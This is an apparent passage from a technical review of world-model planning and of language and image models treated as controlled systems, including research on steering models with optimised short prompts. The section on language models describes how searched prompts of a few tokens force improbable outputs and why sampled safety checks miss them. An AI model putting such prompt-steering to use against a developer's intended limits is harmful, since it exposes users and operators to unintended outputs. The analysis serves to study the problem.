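Together these give D(û) ≤ D(u*) + 2g. In the example g is 2.1, so the bound allows a loss of up to 4.2, and the actual loss is 2.0. No smaller multiple of g would work in general. If the model predicted 2.0 for both plans, g would be 1.0, and a planner that chose the worse plan would lose 2.0, which is 2g.

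A small g guarantees a small loss, but the loss can also be small when g is large. For example, a model that adds 100 to every cost has a g of 100 and still ranks all plans correctly. The planner only needs the right order near the top of its list, so the paper's claim that agreement between predicted and true cost is "the sole objective for control" is too strong.

### Underestimates and overestimates

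Keeping the signs of the model's errors gives a sharper bound. The regret is at most the amount by which the model overestimates how bad the best plan is plus the amount by which it underestimates how bad the chosen plan is, here 0.1 + 2.1 = 2.2. An error that makes a bad plan look worse does no harm, because the planner would reject the plan anyway, but one that makes it look better can lead the planner to choose it. The paper calls a plan that looks best in the model but is bad in reality a "hole".

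Overestimating the best plan can also lead to a bad choice, and the paper's own inequality includes this error, although the paper concludes that only underestimates matter. If the model predicted 3.5 for plan A and correctly predicted 3.0 for plan B, the planner would choose B, which is 2.0 worse than A, even though the model underestimated neither plan. This is less of a danger in a large search, because several candidates are usually almost as good as the best one and the model would have to overestimate all of them, whereas a single underestimated plan is enough to mislead the planner.

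### Why validation error can miss the gap

Developers usually judge a world model by its validation error, the average prediction error on recordings kept out of training. If one prediction in 10,000 is off by 2 and the rest are perfect, this average is only 0.0002, but the planner may pick the plan that depends on the bad prediction.

A planner also tries actions that nobody recorded, and these can lead off the data manifold. If the planner visits no region of latent space more than 50 times as often as the recordings do, the model's average squared error on the planner's states is at most 50 times its validation error. This kind of bound fails when the planner visits a region with no recordings, because a model can predict every recording perfectly and still be wrong there by any amount.

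The paper infers from this that the correlation between validation error and success must approach zero once planners leave the data, but that does not follow. Even without a guarantee, the two can still be correlated, because a network that fits the recordings better may also tend to extrapolate better, though only experiments can show whether it does.

### How easily actions lead off the data

The controllability Gramian measures how far inputs move the state in each direction. Its off-manifold part keeps only the directions perpendicular to the data manifold, which the paper treats as a flat subspace. If P is the projection onto those directions, the size of this part over H steps is

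T = ‖PB‖² + ‖PAB‖² + … + ‖PAᴴ⁻¹B‖²

If the recordings show only carts standing still at various positions, the data manifold is the line x₂ = 0, and P keeps only the velocity. For the first section's cart, whose input changes its velocity, T over two steps is 1 + 1 = 2, so random inputs with variance σ² produce a velocity with variance 2σ². For the other cart, whose input shifts its position directly, T is zero, and no input takes it off the manifold. A larger Gramian usually means more control, but when its off-manifold part is larger, actions more easily take the model to states where nobody has measured its error.

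The paper turns T into a bound on the regret by assuming that the one-step error is at most δ₀ on the manifold and grows by at most L per unit of distance from it. If actions have standard deviation σ, the regret is at most

2G (δ₀ + Lρ + Lσ√T)

where G measures how much errors grow during a rollout and ρ is how far the system strays from the manifold without any input. In simulations of artificial systems, the planner lost nothing when either L or T was close to zero. When neither was, it lost 0.61 on average in a mildly nonlinear system and 11.9 in a strongly nonlinear one. The bounds for these systems were 20.5 and 564, so they held but were too loose to be useful as estimates. T also describes the average effect of random actions, and a planner that searches for extreme plans may go further.

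A more basic problem is that a fitted model can miss the off-manifold part entirely. If all recorded states lie in a flat subspace, a least-squares fit predicts only states in that subspace, so T is zero whatever the real actions do. For the cart that nobody pushed, the smallest coefficients that fit the log set B̂ to zero. The artificial systems avoid this problem because the researchers chose the matrices. To estimate T from a fitted model, an engineer would need some recordings of actions that lead off the manifold.

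### Planning tests with trained models

The researchers also trained world models from images, with a small encoder and the SIGReg term that LeWorldModel uses. The tasks were TwoRoom, in which an agent moves between two rooms through a doorway, and the block-pushing task PushT. Half of the models trained only on one-step prediction, and the other half also trained on longer rollouts. With each model, the researchers planned five model steps ahead using the cross-entropy method, with 300 candidate sequences per round.

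| Task | Training loss | Success of the three models | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | one step | 90%, 86%, 88% | 88.0% |
| TwoRoom | rollout | 86%, 90%, 90% | 88.7% |
| PushT | one step | 84%, 78%, 92% | 84.7% |
| PushT | rollout | 92%, 90%, 92% | 91.3% |

The three one-step models for PushT had validation errors within about 8% of each other, yet their success rates differed by up to fourteen points. Across all runs, the rank correlation between validation error and success was 0.024. A second score predicted success better, with a rank correlation of 0.62. It measures how well the model's rollouts match what happens in the states the planner reaches. Computing it requires executing the planner's actions as well as replaying recordings.

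These numbers fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. If each success rate comes from 50 trials, as the even percentages suggest, chance gives it a standard deviation of about 5 points, which could account for much of the spread. With twelve models, the 95% confidence interval is about -0.56 to 0.59 for the first correlation and about 0.07 to 0.88 for the second. The researchers call for a replication with five training runs per setting. They also report that choosing models by the second score worked no better than choosing by measured success.

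In the same runs, the one-step error fell to about 0.01, while the predictor's estimated sensitivity to leaving the data rose to between 10 and 11 and stayed there. The paper presents this estimate as the more informative signal during training. But according to an appendix, a proxy of this kind tracked success in the opposite direction, so a developer could not use it to choose a model.

As a remedy, the researchers tested an extra training term that requires a linear readout to recover the true low-dimensional state, such as positions, from the predicted latent state. The argument for a linear readout is that a linear relation learned on the data also holds elsewhere. This is correct if the data span the whole latent space, but if they fill only a flat subspace, the relation may fail outside it. The readout raised success by 7.8 points on Cube, 5.0 on TwoRoom, 2.8 on PushT and 1.2 on Reacher,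 with two to four training runs per task. It requires the true state during training, which video does not provide. According to the paper, the readout neither creates nor removes holes.

To fix the holes themselves, the paper suggests recording what happens after the actions that the planner wrongly favours, or adding a penalty to the predicted cost that grows with distance from the data. The penalty is similar to how UNISafe treats unfamiliar steps as failures. If the penalty is at least as large as the model's underestimate of the cost for every plan, no plan looks better than it is. The planner's loss is then at most the difference between the best plan's penalised cost and its true cost. In the first example, a penalty of 2.1 on plan B would raise its predicted cost to 3.0, and the planner would choose A. But if the best plan leads through unfamiliar states, the penalty may rule it out.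 The paper does not test the penalty.

### Distance in latent space is not distance in steps

In the regret bound, the true cost is latent distance to the goal. With a perfect model, g would be zero and the planner would find the plan that ends closest to the goal in latent space. That plan can still be poor if latent distance is a bad guide to how many steps remain. In Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's study, LeWorldModel predicted accurately in CartPole but earned low reward, which shows that a good model need not lead to good plans.

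*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* examines this fault in TwoRoom. The researchers chose 100 distant goals that an agent can reach within the 50 actions allowed, half in the agent's own room and half across the wall. Planning by latent distance with LeWorldModel succeeded on only 7.0% of them. The latent state still encoded the agent's position, which a linear readout recovered with a typical error of 1.8 pixels. On a second set of 40 goals, increasing the search from 300 candidates and 10 rounds to 1,000 candidates and 20 rounds left one of the models at a 2.5% success rate.

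Most of the failure came from the many latent directions that have little to do with position. The wall was not the main cause, even though a straight line through it is shorter than the route through the doorway, because the agent reached only 10% of the goals in its own room. The two directions that encode position contributed less than 1% of the squared latent distance between predicted end states and goals, so the other directions largely decided which plan looked best. When the planner measured distance only along those two directions, success on the second set rose from 1.7% to 90.8%. Half of these goals were across the wall, so the agent must have reached at least four fifths of those, using a cost that ignores the wall. Presumably this worked because the model's dynamics include the wall, so a plan that runs into it is predicted to end far from the goal.

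### Learning the number of steps from recordings

A developer may not know which latent directions matter for a new task. Trajectory reachability metrics (TRM) learn a planning objective from the order of events in recordings. The world model stays fixed while a small additional network learns to predict how many steps separate two latent states from the same recording. During planning, the network's estimate replaces the latent distance between the predicted end state and the goal.

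In TwoRoom, this raised success on the distant goals from 7.0% to 96.7%. The network was not trained on any recording that contained a test start or goal. Shuffling the step counts among the training pairs reduced success to zero, so the gain came from the order of events. In one of the three models, the rank correlation between a plan's cost and the true path length from its end to the goal rose from 0.02 to 0.73. On the second set of goals, success averaged 97.5% when the training pairs were drawn from across whole recordings, but 36.7% when they were at most 50 steps apart.

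The number of steps in a recording is an imperfect label for distance, because an agent that wanders may take 60 steps between two points that are 5 steps apart. TRM also assigns the same distance in both directions, which is wrong where an action is irreversible. In the corridor with the pit, a recording of an agent drifting from cell 3 into the pit would teach the network that cell 3 and the pit are two steps apart. That is correct for entering the pit, but the agent cannot get back out.

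*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ordered pairs and a time limit instead. Its method, RC-aux (reachability-correction auxiliary objective), trains a network R(z, z′, h) to estimate the probability that an agent can get from latent state z to z′ within h steps. If z′ follows z by 8 steps in a recording, the pair counts as reachable for h = 10 and unreachable for h = 5. Because the label depends on h, the network can't succeed just by recognising that two states come from the same recording. Pairs from different recordings count as unreachable for every h, which is sometimes wrong, since two recordings may pass through neighbouring states.

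Unlike TRM, RC-aux also changes the world model. The encoder trains together with R, and the latent dynamics train on rollouts of several steps. During planning, R can discount the latent distance. For each candidate plan, the planner finds the highest probability R, over the intermediate states, that the goal is within reach in the steps that remain. The cost is then

latent distance at the end × (1 - λR)

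with a small minimum for the second factor. Suppose λ is 0.85. A plan that ends at a distance of 1.0 with R = 0.1 costs about 0.92, and one that ends at 1.5 with R = 0.9 costs about 0.35, so the planner prefers the second although it ends further away.

The table compares planning by plain latent distance with planning by the two methods. For RC-aux, the comparison model is a LeWorldModel trained further without the new terms.

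| Method | Task | Latent distance | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | TwoRoom, distant goals, LeWorldModel | 7.0% | 96.7% |
| TRM | TwoRoom, distant goals, PLDM | 32.7% | 84.0% |
| TRM | TopoNav (grid maze) | 15.0% | 87.5% |
| TRM network trained on true positions | PushT, goal 25 steps ahead | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| TRM network trained on true positions | PushT, goal 50 steps ahead | 40.0% | 52.7% |
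| TRM network trained on true positions | PushT, goal 75 steps ahead | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| RC-aux | Wall (navigation around an obstacle) | 52.8% | 83.6% |
| RC-aux | TwoRoom | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| RC-aux | Reacher | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| RC-aux | Cube | 72.8% | 76.0% |
| RC-aux | PushT | 91.2% | 90.8% |

PLDM is another world model that plans in latent space. Both papers include TwoRoom, but LeWorldModel starts from 7.0% in one and 88.8% in the other. TRM deliberately selected distant goals, so the size of its gain depends heavily on that choice. TopoNav is an easier test than it looks because it uses hand-designed features and exact dynamics instead of a learned model. Its candidates also include the shortest route and eleven variations of it, so the planner only has to recognise a good plan rather than find one. In PushT, the network learned distances between true positions and angles, and the planner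 added the network's output to the latent distance, so the PushT results don't show that step counts help with pushing.

RC-aux gained most on Wall. On Reacher and Cube, its gains were smaller than the variation between groups of test episodes. Li and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately, with the planner using plain latent distance. On Wall, success rose from 52.8% to 69.6% with training on longer rollouts, to 60.0% with the reachability term alone, and to 74.8% with both. The rest of the gain on Wall came from using R in the planner.

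The gain from longer rollouts contradicts the claim in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* that training on them leaves success unchanged because it uses only recorded trajectories. That paper's own PushT models also did better with longer rollouts. They probably help because the model receives its own slightly wrong predictions as input, so it learns to predict from states slightly off the data manifold.

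Neither method removes the first fault, because the planner now searches for plans with a low TRM cost or a high R, and both come from networks that can be wrong about unfamiliar latent states. RC-aux takes the highest R over all intermediate states, so one state wrongly rated as within reach is enough to make a bad plan score well. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by also training R on the model's own predicted states, but only for action sequences that occur in the recordings.

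### Larger and less tidy tasks

The regret bound applies to a model of any size, as long as the planner chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost. But knowing g requires the true cost of every candidate plan, which a robot in a kitchen can't measure. The experiments used small models on simulated tasks. RC-aux, for instance, has 18.7 million parameters.

Several results suggest that reachability methods would struggle when the recordings miss an important connection or the layout changes. The TRM paper tested a related network, trained on true path lengths, with recordings that contained no states near the doorway. It succeeded on none of the distant goals, but on all of them when half of the recorded states were near the doorway. Moving the doorway along the wall reduced success to 70% or 44%, depending on the position, and turning the wall by 90 degrees reduced it to zero. Using such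 a method in a building would require recordings that pass through every important connection.

Longer tasks also make the labels less reliable. Over all pairs in TwoRoom, the rank correlation between steps in the recording and true path length was 0.88. Among pairs 76 to 100 steps apart, it was only 0.20, partly because pairs in that narrow band differ less in length. In PushT with distant goals, the network trained on true positions ranked plans much better than latent distance did, but success rose only modestly. The remaining failures must have other causes, such as errors in predicting contact or too few good plans among the candidates.

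Better image features may make some of this correction unnecessary. Li and colleagues list results for DINO-WM, which plans by latent distance on features from a large pretrained image encoder. It succeeds on 96% of Wall trials, 100% of TwoRoom trials and 86% of Cube trials, ahead of RC-aux on all three, although the test conditions may differ. It does worse than RC-aux on Reacher and PushT and is far slower, taking about 4.5 seconds to score 512 plans in PushT, while RC-aux scores 1,024 in 0.035 seconds.

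The largest test of RC-aux used LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated robot manipulation tasks. With the same training protocol, average success was 81.2% with RC-aux's latent states and 71.2% with LeWorldModel's. A network trained to output actions controlled the robot, and no planner searched through the model. The gain therefore shows that RC-aux's latent states are more useful for learning actions, but not whether they would mislead a planner less.

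## Language and image models treated as controlled systems

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. If we treat that text as the state and the user's words as the inputs, the model formally fits the definition of a world model. We can then ask which outputs a user can reach, and whether there are any that no user can reach. Model error matters less here than in robotics, where the world model can be wrong about the robot. A chatbot is itself the system that the user controls, so results about the model apply directly to the real system. The number of states makes controllability hard to analyze. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and room for 1,000 of them, there are 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts, and nobody has a rank test for controllability that covers the way a conversation moves through them.

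### Context, prompt and readout

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, translate the terms of control theory as follows:

- The state is the context, which means all the tokens so far.
- The input at each step is either a token that the user adds or nothing.
- If the user adds a token, it joins the context. Otherwise the model adds one.
- The readout is whatever we measure in the state, in their case the last few tokens.

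A readout can also be an attribute of the output, such as its length or the formality score a classifier gives it. For an image model, it can be the number of objects a detector finds. Classifiers and detectors make mistakes, so a reachable set of measured values may differ from the set a person would report.

Unlike the cart, this system has a state that grows with every token, and because tokens are discrete, an input can't be made slightly larger. The user could also reach any output by typing it, so Bhargava and colleagues count only the tokens that the model produces.

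Language models usually draw each token at random from the probabilities they predict. Under greedy decoding, they always take the most likely token instead, so each prompt leads to exactly one output. There are far fewer prompts of up to 10 tokens than outputs of 11 tokens, so from any given context, nearly all 11-token outputs are unreachable with such prompts, whatever the model has learned. Anyone claiming that a language model is controllable therefore has to restrict the target outputs. One 2023 paper restricted them to meanings, and another restricted them to single tokens in its experiments.

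### Steering a model to a meaning

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) define a meaning as a set of sentences that some classifier treats as equivalent. If the classifier sorts replies into polite, rude and neutral, there are three meanings, and a user who wants a polite reply succeeds if the model produces any polite sentence. The classifier can't come from the text alone, so people have to supply it, for example by labelling or ranking sentences.

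Their argument has four ingredients:

- A sentence is meaningful if one could assemble it from pieces of text found on the Internet.
- A model is well trained if every sentence that it generates with more than some small probability is meaningful.
- A chatbot is attentive if every token from the user affects what it produces next. Soatto and colleagues say that predicting Internet text does not guarantee this and that later training on instructions can provide it.
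- When we look only at meanings, the model's step from one context to the next is effectively a bijection. Each meaning leads to exactly one other, and each target meaning has exactly one that leads to it.

Soatto and colleagues then prove a sufficient condition for controllability. In their model of a conversation, the user and the chatbot take turns, so the user writes every second entry directly and has to induce the chatbot to write the others. If changing one particular user entry, with everything else fixed, is enough to produce any response, the user can set the chatbot's entries one after another. The researchers conclude that a well-trained, attentive chatbot is controllable in the space of meanings, so that for every meaning, some choice of prompts almost surely leads there in a finite number of steps.

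Most of this conclusion comes from the bijection, which they postulate but do not prove. They note that checking it by exhaustive search is impossible in practice. The definition of a well-trained model contributes little, because a model that answers "Hello." to everything meets it, and no prompt can steer that model. Part of the postulate is also hard to believe, because if only one meaning can lead to the reply "Yes.", then all questions with that answer have the same meaning. The conclusion that every meaning can be reached requires only the other part, that each meaning has some prompt that leads to it, but this is very close to the conclusion itself.

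The restriction to meaningful text also leaves out many inputs that users can type. Soatto and colleagues say their theory cannot predict the reachable set of a chatbot given gibberish. Bhargava and colleagues consider this a serious practical limit and allow any sequence of tokens as a prompt.

### A bound for one attention layer

Bhargava and colleagues prove that some outputs of a self-attention layer are unreachable. Self-attention is the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. At each token, the layer outputs a weighted average of value vectors, one for every token in the context. Each vector's weight is proportional to the exponential of a score.

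Take one token of a fixed context. Let y be the layer's output there without a prompt, and let g be the sum of the exponentials over the context. If the user adds k prompt tokens with scores s₁ to sₖ and value vectors v₁ to vₖ, the output becomes

(g y + Σ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ) / (g + Σ exp(sⱼ))

To equal a target y\*, this output must have no component perpendicular to y\*. The prompt therefore has to cancel y⊥, the perpendicular part of y. Its power to do so is limited if the vectors that represent its tokens have length at most M_u. In that case no score exceeds

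α = σ_q σ_k M_u M_x / √d

and no value vector is longer than σ_v M_u. Here σ_q, σ_k and σ_v are the largest singular values of the layer's query, key and value matrices, M_x is the length of the longest context vector, and d is the dimension of the keys. The target is therefore unreachable with k prompt tokens if

‖y⊥‖ > kγ, where γ = e^α σ_v M_u / g

Suppose g = 1, y = (0, 1) and the target is (1, 0), and each prompt token has a weight of at most 2 before normalisation and a value vector of length at most 0.2. Then γ = 0.4, and the theorem rules out the target for one or two prompt tokens but not for three. In fact, no number of tokens is enough, because the output is an average of vectors whose first entry is at most 0.2. A target that the theorem does not rule out may therefore still be unreachable.

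The bound can also be very loose because γ grows exponentially with α. At α = 10, it allows one prompt token as much weight as about 22,000 context tokens that each have a score of zero. The theorem takes the vectors of the context tokens as fixed, but a language model stacks many attention layers with other operations between them, and by the later layers the prompt has already changed those vectors. Bhargava and colleagues list extending the theorem to complete transformer blocks as an open problem.

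### Experiments with short prompts

Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts that make a whole model produce a chosen next token. They placed a prompt of up to 10 tokens before each of a set of Wikipedia passages, then checked whether the model continued the passage with the chosen token under greedy decoding. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b.

| Target token | Models | Targets for which the search found a prompt |
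|---|---|---|
| The actual next token of the passage | all three | over 97% |
| One of the 75 tokens that the model rates most likely | all three | over 85% |
| Any token, drawn evenly from most to least likely | Falcon-7b | 46% |

The first row covers 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens, and the second covers 25 passages. In the third row, the prompt length needed had almost no relation to how likely the token was without the prompt. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely, so an output's low probability in ordinary use is no evidence that a prompt can't produce it.

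Bhargava and colleagues call a model k-ε controllable on a dataset if prompts of up to k tokens can reach at least a share 1 − ε of the targets. When the target is the actual next token, Falcon-7b meets this definition with k = 10 and ε of about 0.03. The figures in the table are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that a target is out of reach, so the true share in the third row may be well above 46%. The experiments control only a single token, and Bhargava and colleagues leave longer outputs and conversations to later work.

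Either account implies that a persistent user who wants to misuse a model may be able to steer it to outputs its developer did not intend, even if ordinary prompts almost never produce them. Soatto and colleagues add that the developer can also use controllability, by designing the sampling procedure to steer the model away before it enters an undesirable region. They compare this to a robot planning a path around obstacles. As with safety filters for robots, the developer must first be able to recognise the region.

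### Estimating a reachable set from samples

*GenCtrl*, a sampling toolkit that researchers at Apple and two universities released in January 2026, examines which values of a measured attribute users get when they make a certain kind of request, and whether those values depend on how the conversation began. The method needs only the model's outputs and makes no assumptions about its architecture. The paper appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference.

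The person running the test chooses the readout, a probability distribution over starting contexts and another over prompts. Since there are only countably many prompts, an exact formality score of one third may be out of reach even if scores very close to it are common. The method therefore accepts an error of up to γ and divides the range of the readout into N bins. For a formality score between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.1, that makes 10 bins. The estimate then works as follows:

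1. Draw a starting context.
2. Draw m sequences of prompts, run a conversation of t turns with each from that start, and measure the last output.
3. Take all values within γ of a measured one as the estimated reachable set. If the readout is a category, take the categories that occurred.
4. Repeat this for k starting contexts.
5. Keep only the values that lie in all k estimated sets. They form the estimated controllable set.

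The theorems in *GenCtrl* specify how large m and k have to be. For m, the user chooses a threshold p and ignores every bin that fewer than a share p of the sampled prompts reach. A bin above the threshold escapes all m samples with a probability of at most (1 - p)^m, so the chance of missing any of up to N such bins is at most N(1 - p)^m. To keep this below δ_R, it is enough that

m ≥ ln(δ_R/N) / ln(1 - p)

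and that m is at least N. With 10 bins, p = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.001, the formula gives 179.6, so each start needs 180 samples.

For k, the user chooses a share α of starts that may fail. With α = 0.1, a bin belongs to the controllable set if it is above the threshold from at least 90% of starts. A bin that falls short of this could still appear in all k estimated sets by luck, but the chance of that is less than 0.9^k. *GenCtrl* adds up the wrongly included bins, weighting each by the share of starts that reach it. If

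k ≥ ln(ε δ_C) / ln(1 - α)

then this total is below ε with a probability of at least (1 - δ_C)(1 - δ_R)^k. With ε = δ_C = 0.05, the formula gives 56.9, so the test needs 57 starts and 57 × 180 = 10,260 samples. The joint confidence is 0.95 × 0.999⁵⁷, or about 90%.

The factor (1 - δ_R)^k is there because all 57 reachable sets have to be right at once. A failure rate of 5% per set, which would be a normal choice for a single estimate, ruins the result:

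| Allowed failure per set (δ_R) | Samples per start | Total samples | Joint confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 104 | 5,928 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 135 | 7,695 | 54% |
| 0.001 | 180 | 10,260 | 90% |

Reducing the failure rate takes few extra samples because the number of samples grows only logarithmically as the rate falls. The toolkit looks for the combination of δ_R and δ_C that reaches a chosen joint confidence with the fewest samples. For 95% confidence in this example, the best combination takes about 12,400 samples.

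### How far the guarantees can be trusted

The formula for m is sound, and the researchers checked it on Gemma3-4B, a small language model. They approximated the true distribution of formality scores with 10,000 replies, then repeated the estimate 200 times. With the recommended 104 samples, the estimate contained every bin above the threshold in more than 95% of repetitions. About 40 samples would have been enough in this case.

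The formula is easy to misapply, and the paper does so in its example of a developer who wants to know whether prompts can bring a toxicity score into a certain range. For 8 bins, p = 0.001 and a failure rate of 0.05, the paper recommends 2,204 samples, but the formula gives 5,073. The lower number results from mixing a base-10 logarithm with a natural one. With 2,204 samples, the bound on the failure probability is 88% instead of 5%.

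The theorem about starts has a gap. Its proof assumes that the estimated reachable sets are accurate, but the formula for m only ensures that they include every bin above the threshold, and they may also include bins below it. Suppose that 5% of prompts lead to a bin from half of the starts and 4% from the other half. Only the first half meet the threshold, so the bin does not belong in the controllable set. But 180 samples nearly always hit it from any start, and it remains after all 57 intersections with a probability of about 98%. This error does little harm if we read the result as a list of outputs that the sampled prompts reached, because they did reach this bin.

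The threshold also has to suit the number of bins. *GenCtrl* used p = 0.05 and γ = 0.1 in all its experiments, including one on average word lengths between 2 and 10 letters. With a tolerance of 0.1 letters, that range has 80 bins. If requests are spread evenly, a model that always produces the requested length puts 1.25% of its outputs into each bin. Every bin is then below the 5% threshold, so the guarantee covers none of them. A low score in that task is therefore weaker evidence of poor controllability than a low score for formality.

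### Results for language models

Each formality test prompted a model for a story with a specified formality score between 0 and 1, and a neural classifier scored the reply. If the score was off, the next prompt stated the requested score, the actual score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. The conversations began with opening lines written by another language model and ran for up to five turns.

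When the request included no examples, none of the three models tested could cover the whole requested range of formality within five turns, and all tended to produce formal text. The researchers then added five example sentences at different levels of formality to the request. The table shows results with such examples after five turns, using greedy decoding. Coverage is the share of the requested range that lies in the estimated controllable set.

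| Attribute | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, 0 to 1 | incomplete | 100% | 100% |
| Average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Text length, 1 to 10 characters | below 80% | below 80% | 80% |
| Even or odd whole number | incomplete | 100% | incomplete |

No model did well on every task. Qwen3-4B covered the full range of formality but almost none of the range of word lengths, where it often produced stock sentences such as "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." Gemma3-4B was best at word length but, from some starting points, could not be steered to produce both even and odd numbers. Sampling tokens at random instead of decoding greedily did not change these general patterns, but it made the replies less faithful to the requests.

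Full coverage of formality is less precise than it sounds, because each measured score counts for everything within 0.1 of it. A model that can produce only the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 therefore covers the whole range. The examples also helped a great deal. In the conversations printed in the paper, Qwen3-4B usually took the example closest to the requested formality and changed a few words.

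One of those conversations shows that feedback need not bring a model closer to its target. Asked for a formality of 96.31%, Qwen3-4B scored 99.72% and was told this was too formal. It then replied with a sentence telling the reader to go to the designated location "at once", which scored 99.64%. In the next two turns it changed the ending to "immediately" and then "without delay", but the score did not fall noticeably, and in the last turn it returned to "at once". The result still counts as a success because it is within 10 percentage points of the request. Many other conversations overshot their target by much more.

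When Qwen3 models received no examples, their coverage of the formality range kept rising with model size, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their accuracy improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and levelled off later. Even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. Control of text length followed a similar pattern, while control of word length improved suddenly at 4 billion parameters.

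All of these models are small by current standards. The trend with size suggests that larger ones would do better on the same tasks, but *GenCtrl* has no results above 14 billion parameters. Performance on one attribute was also a poor guide to performance on another, even within a single model.

### Results for image models

In the counting task, the researchers asked image generators for 0 to 20 objects of a given kind on a white background, then counted the results with an object detector. They tested 80 kinds of object. The best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects, although the median correlation between its counts and the requested numbers was above 0.9. Results varied widely between kinds of object. Because every test began from the same empty context, controllability here means only reachability.

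Placing an object in a requested position, either one of the four corners or the centre, was harder. The models mostly put the object in the centre, less often at the bottom and least often at the top. FLUX-s did place objects in all five positions, but often not in the one the prompt requested.

When asked for a percentage of colour saturation, the image models FLUX-s and SDXL produced images across the entire range, so their coverage was complete. But the saturation of an image barely correlated with the percentage requested (correlations below 0.1). *GenCtrl* calls saturation "not controllable" in its main text, while an appendix calls the same two models theoretically controllable. Both descriptions are defensible, because every level of saturation is reachable with some prompt in the sample, but a user who asks for a particular level doesn't get it. The models are therefore controllable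 in the formal sense but have almost no steerability. A user who can measure saturation could still make many requests and keep an image that fits.

SmolLM3-3B showed the opposite combination in the even-odd number task. It usually produced the kind of number the prompt asked for, so its average accuracy was high. But it failed to produce one of the two kinds from too many starting points, so the task counts as uncontrollable.

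### "Controllable" in 2023 and "seldom controllable" in 2026

Soatto and colleagues conclude that well-trained chatbots are controllable, and Bhargava and colleagues find short prompts for most of the tokens they try. *GenCtrl* reports that language and image models are "seldom controllable on simple tasks". These statements are about different inputs, targets and standards of success:

| | Inputs | Target | Success |
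|---|---|---|---|
| Soatto and colleagues | any meaningful prompts | a meaning | some prompts lead there almost surely |
| Bhargava and colleagues | any 10 tokens or fewer, including nonsense | one particular next token | a search finds a prompt |
| *GenCtrl* | requests that follow a template | a value of a measured attribute | at least 5% of the requests lead there, from at least 90% of starts |

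The 2023 papers count an output as reachable if any possible prompt produces it. *GenCtrl* fixes the wording of the request and varies little except the requested value, so it measures what a user gets by asking in that way. An output can easily meet the earlier standard and fail the later one. Suppose that from every start, one sampled request in 1,000 leads to a very informal story. The story is then reachable from every start, but 180 samples from one start have an 84% chance of missing it. To stay in the estimated set, it has to turn up in the samples from all 57 starts, which practically never happens.

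*GenCtrl* checked that some input could produce the requested formality scores before reporting that the models failed to cover them. Its negative results therefore show that the templates, with or without examples and feedback, are not a dependable way to get the requested output. They are little evidence about the limits of the models, and a different template could change the result.

### Outcomes that sampling misses

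A developer might want to use the same method to show that a model will not produce harmful output. *GenCtrl* suggests reducing the readout to two bins, safe and unsafe, which keeps the number of samples small. With p = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.001, 149 samples per start are enough. If none is unsafe, *GenCtrl* says the unsafe set is unreachable with a probability of at least 1 - δ_R. This overstates the theorem, which shows only that, with that probability, fewer than 5% of prompts from the sampling distribution lead to unsafe output. If one prompt in 1,000 produces an unsafe output, 149 samples will include no unsafe output 86% of the time.

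The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the threshold. Lowering the threshold to one in 1,000 takes about 7,600 samples per start, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 7.6 million. Even at one in a million, a service that answers 100 million similar prompts a day could produce up to 100 unsafe outputs daily without anyone trying to cause them.

The intersection over starts is also the wrong operation for a developer who wants to rule out harm. If the model produces an output readily after one kind of opening but never after any other, that output drops out of the controllable set as soon as the sample includes a different opening. This is correct for a user who wants a dependable tool, but the developer needs the union of the reachable sets, because a harmful output matters even if it is reachable from only one start.

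Deliberate search is a greater problem than bad luck. According to Bhargava and colleagues, Falcon models have a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁸ possible ten-token prompts. If a billion of these produced a certain output, a random ten-token prompt would do so with a probability of about 10⁻³⁹, and no feasible random sample would contain one. Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts deliberately and found one for nearly half of the arbitrarily chosen tokens. A user with a goal changes the distribution of prompts, so the guarantee no longer applies, just as a conformal error bound no longer applies when a new planner changes the distribution of trajectories.

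*GenCtrl* mentions adversarial inputs as a future use. A developer could draw the prompts from an automated search instead of a template, which would uncover more of the reachable set. The threshold p would then apply only to that search, and a better search might find outputs it missed. Only an over-approximation of the reachable set can rule out an output for every prompt, and the attention theorem of Bhargava and colleagues provides one for a single layer.

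## How closely large video world models follow actions

A large video world model takes the frames of a scene so far and an action, and generates the next frames or the latent states that represent them. Developers train many of these models mainly on internet video, which shows what usually happens next but rarely records the actions that caused it. The output can therefore look realistic but follow the user's actions poorly. For example, a user who presses the key for "left" may get a realistic view of a street that keeps moving straight ahead. A reachable set computed from such a model would describe how scenes usually continue rather than what actions can achieve.

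### Where the actions come from

Robot logs are the most direct source of action data. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Meta trained in two stages. First, an encoder with about a billion parameters learned from over a million hours of video without action labels, by predicting the latent representation of hidden parts of each clip. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings. This second model is called V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". It uses each frame's latent state, the gripper's pose and the action to predict the latent state of the next frame.

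An action is seven numbers that give the changes in the gripper's position, orientation and opening over a quarter of a second. The researchers computed these changes from recorded poses, not from the operator's commands. If the arm pressed against a table without moving, the recorded action is zero. The data therefore contain no examples of a commanded movement blocked by an obstacle.

Video games provide a second kind of action, keyboard and mouse input. Genie 2 (Google DeepMind, 2024) turns a picture into a 3D scene that a person or an AI agent can explore with these controls. A key press specifies a direction but not a distance, so how far the player moves per press depends on what the model learned.

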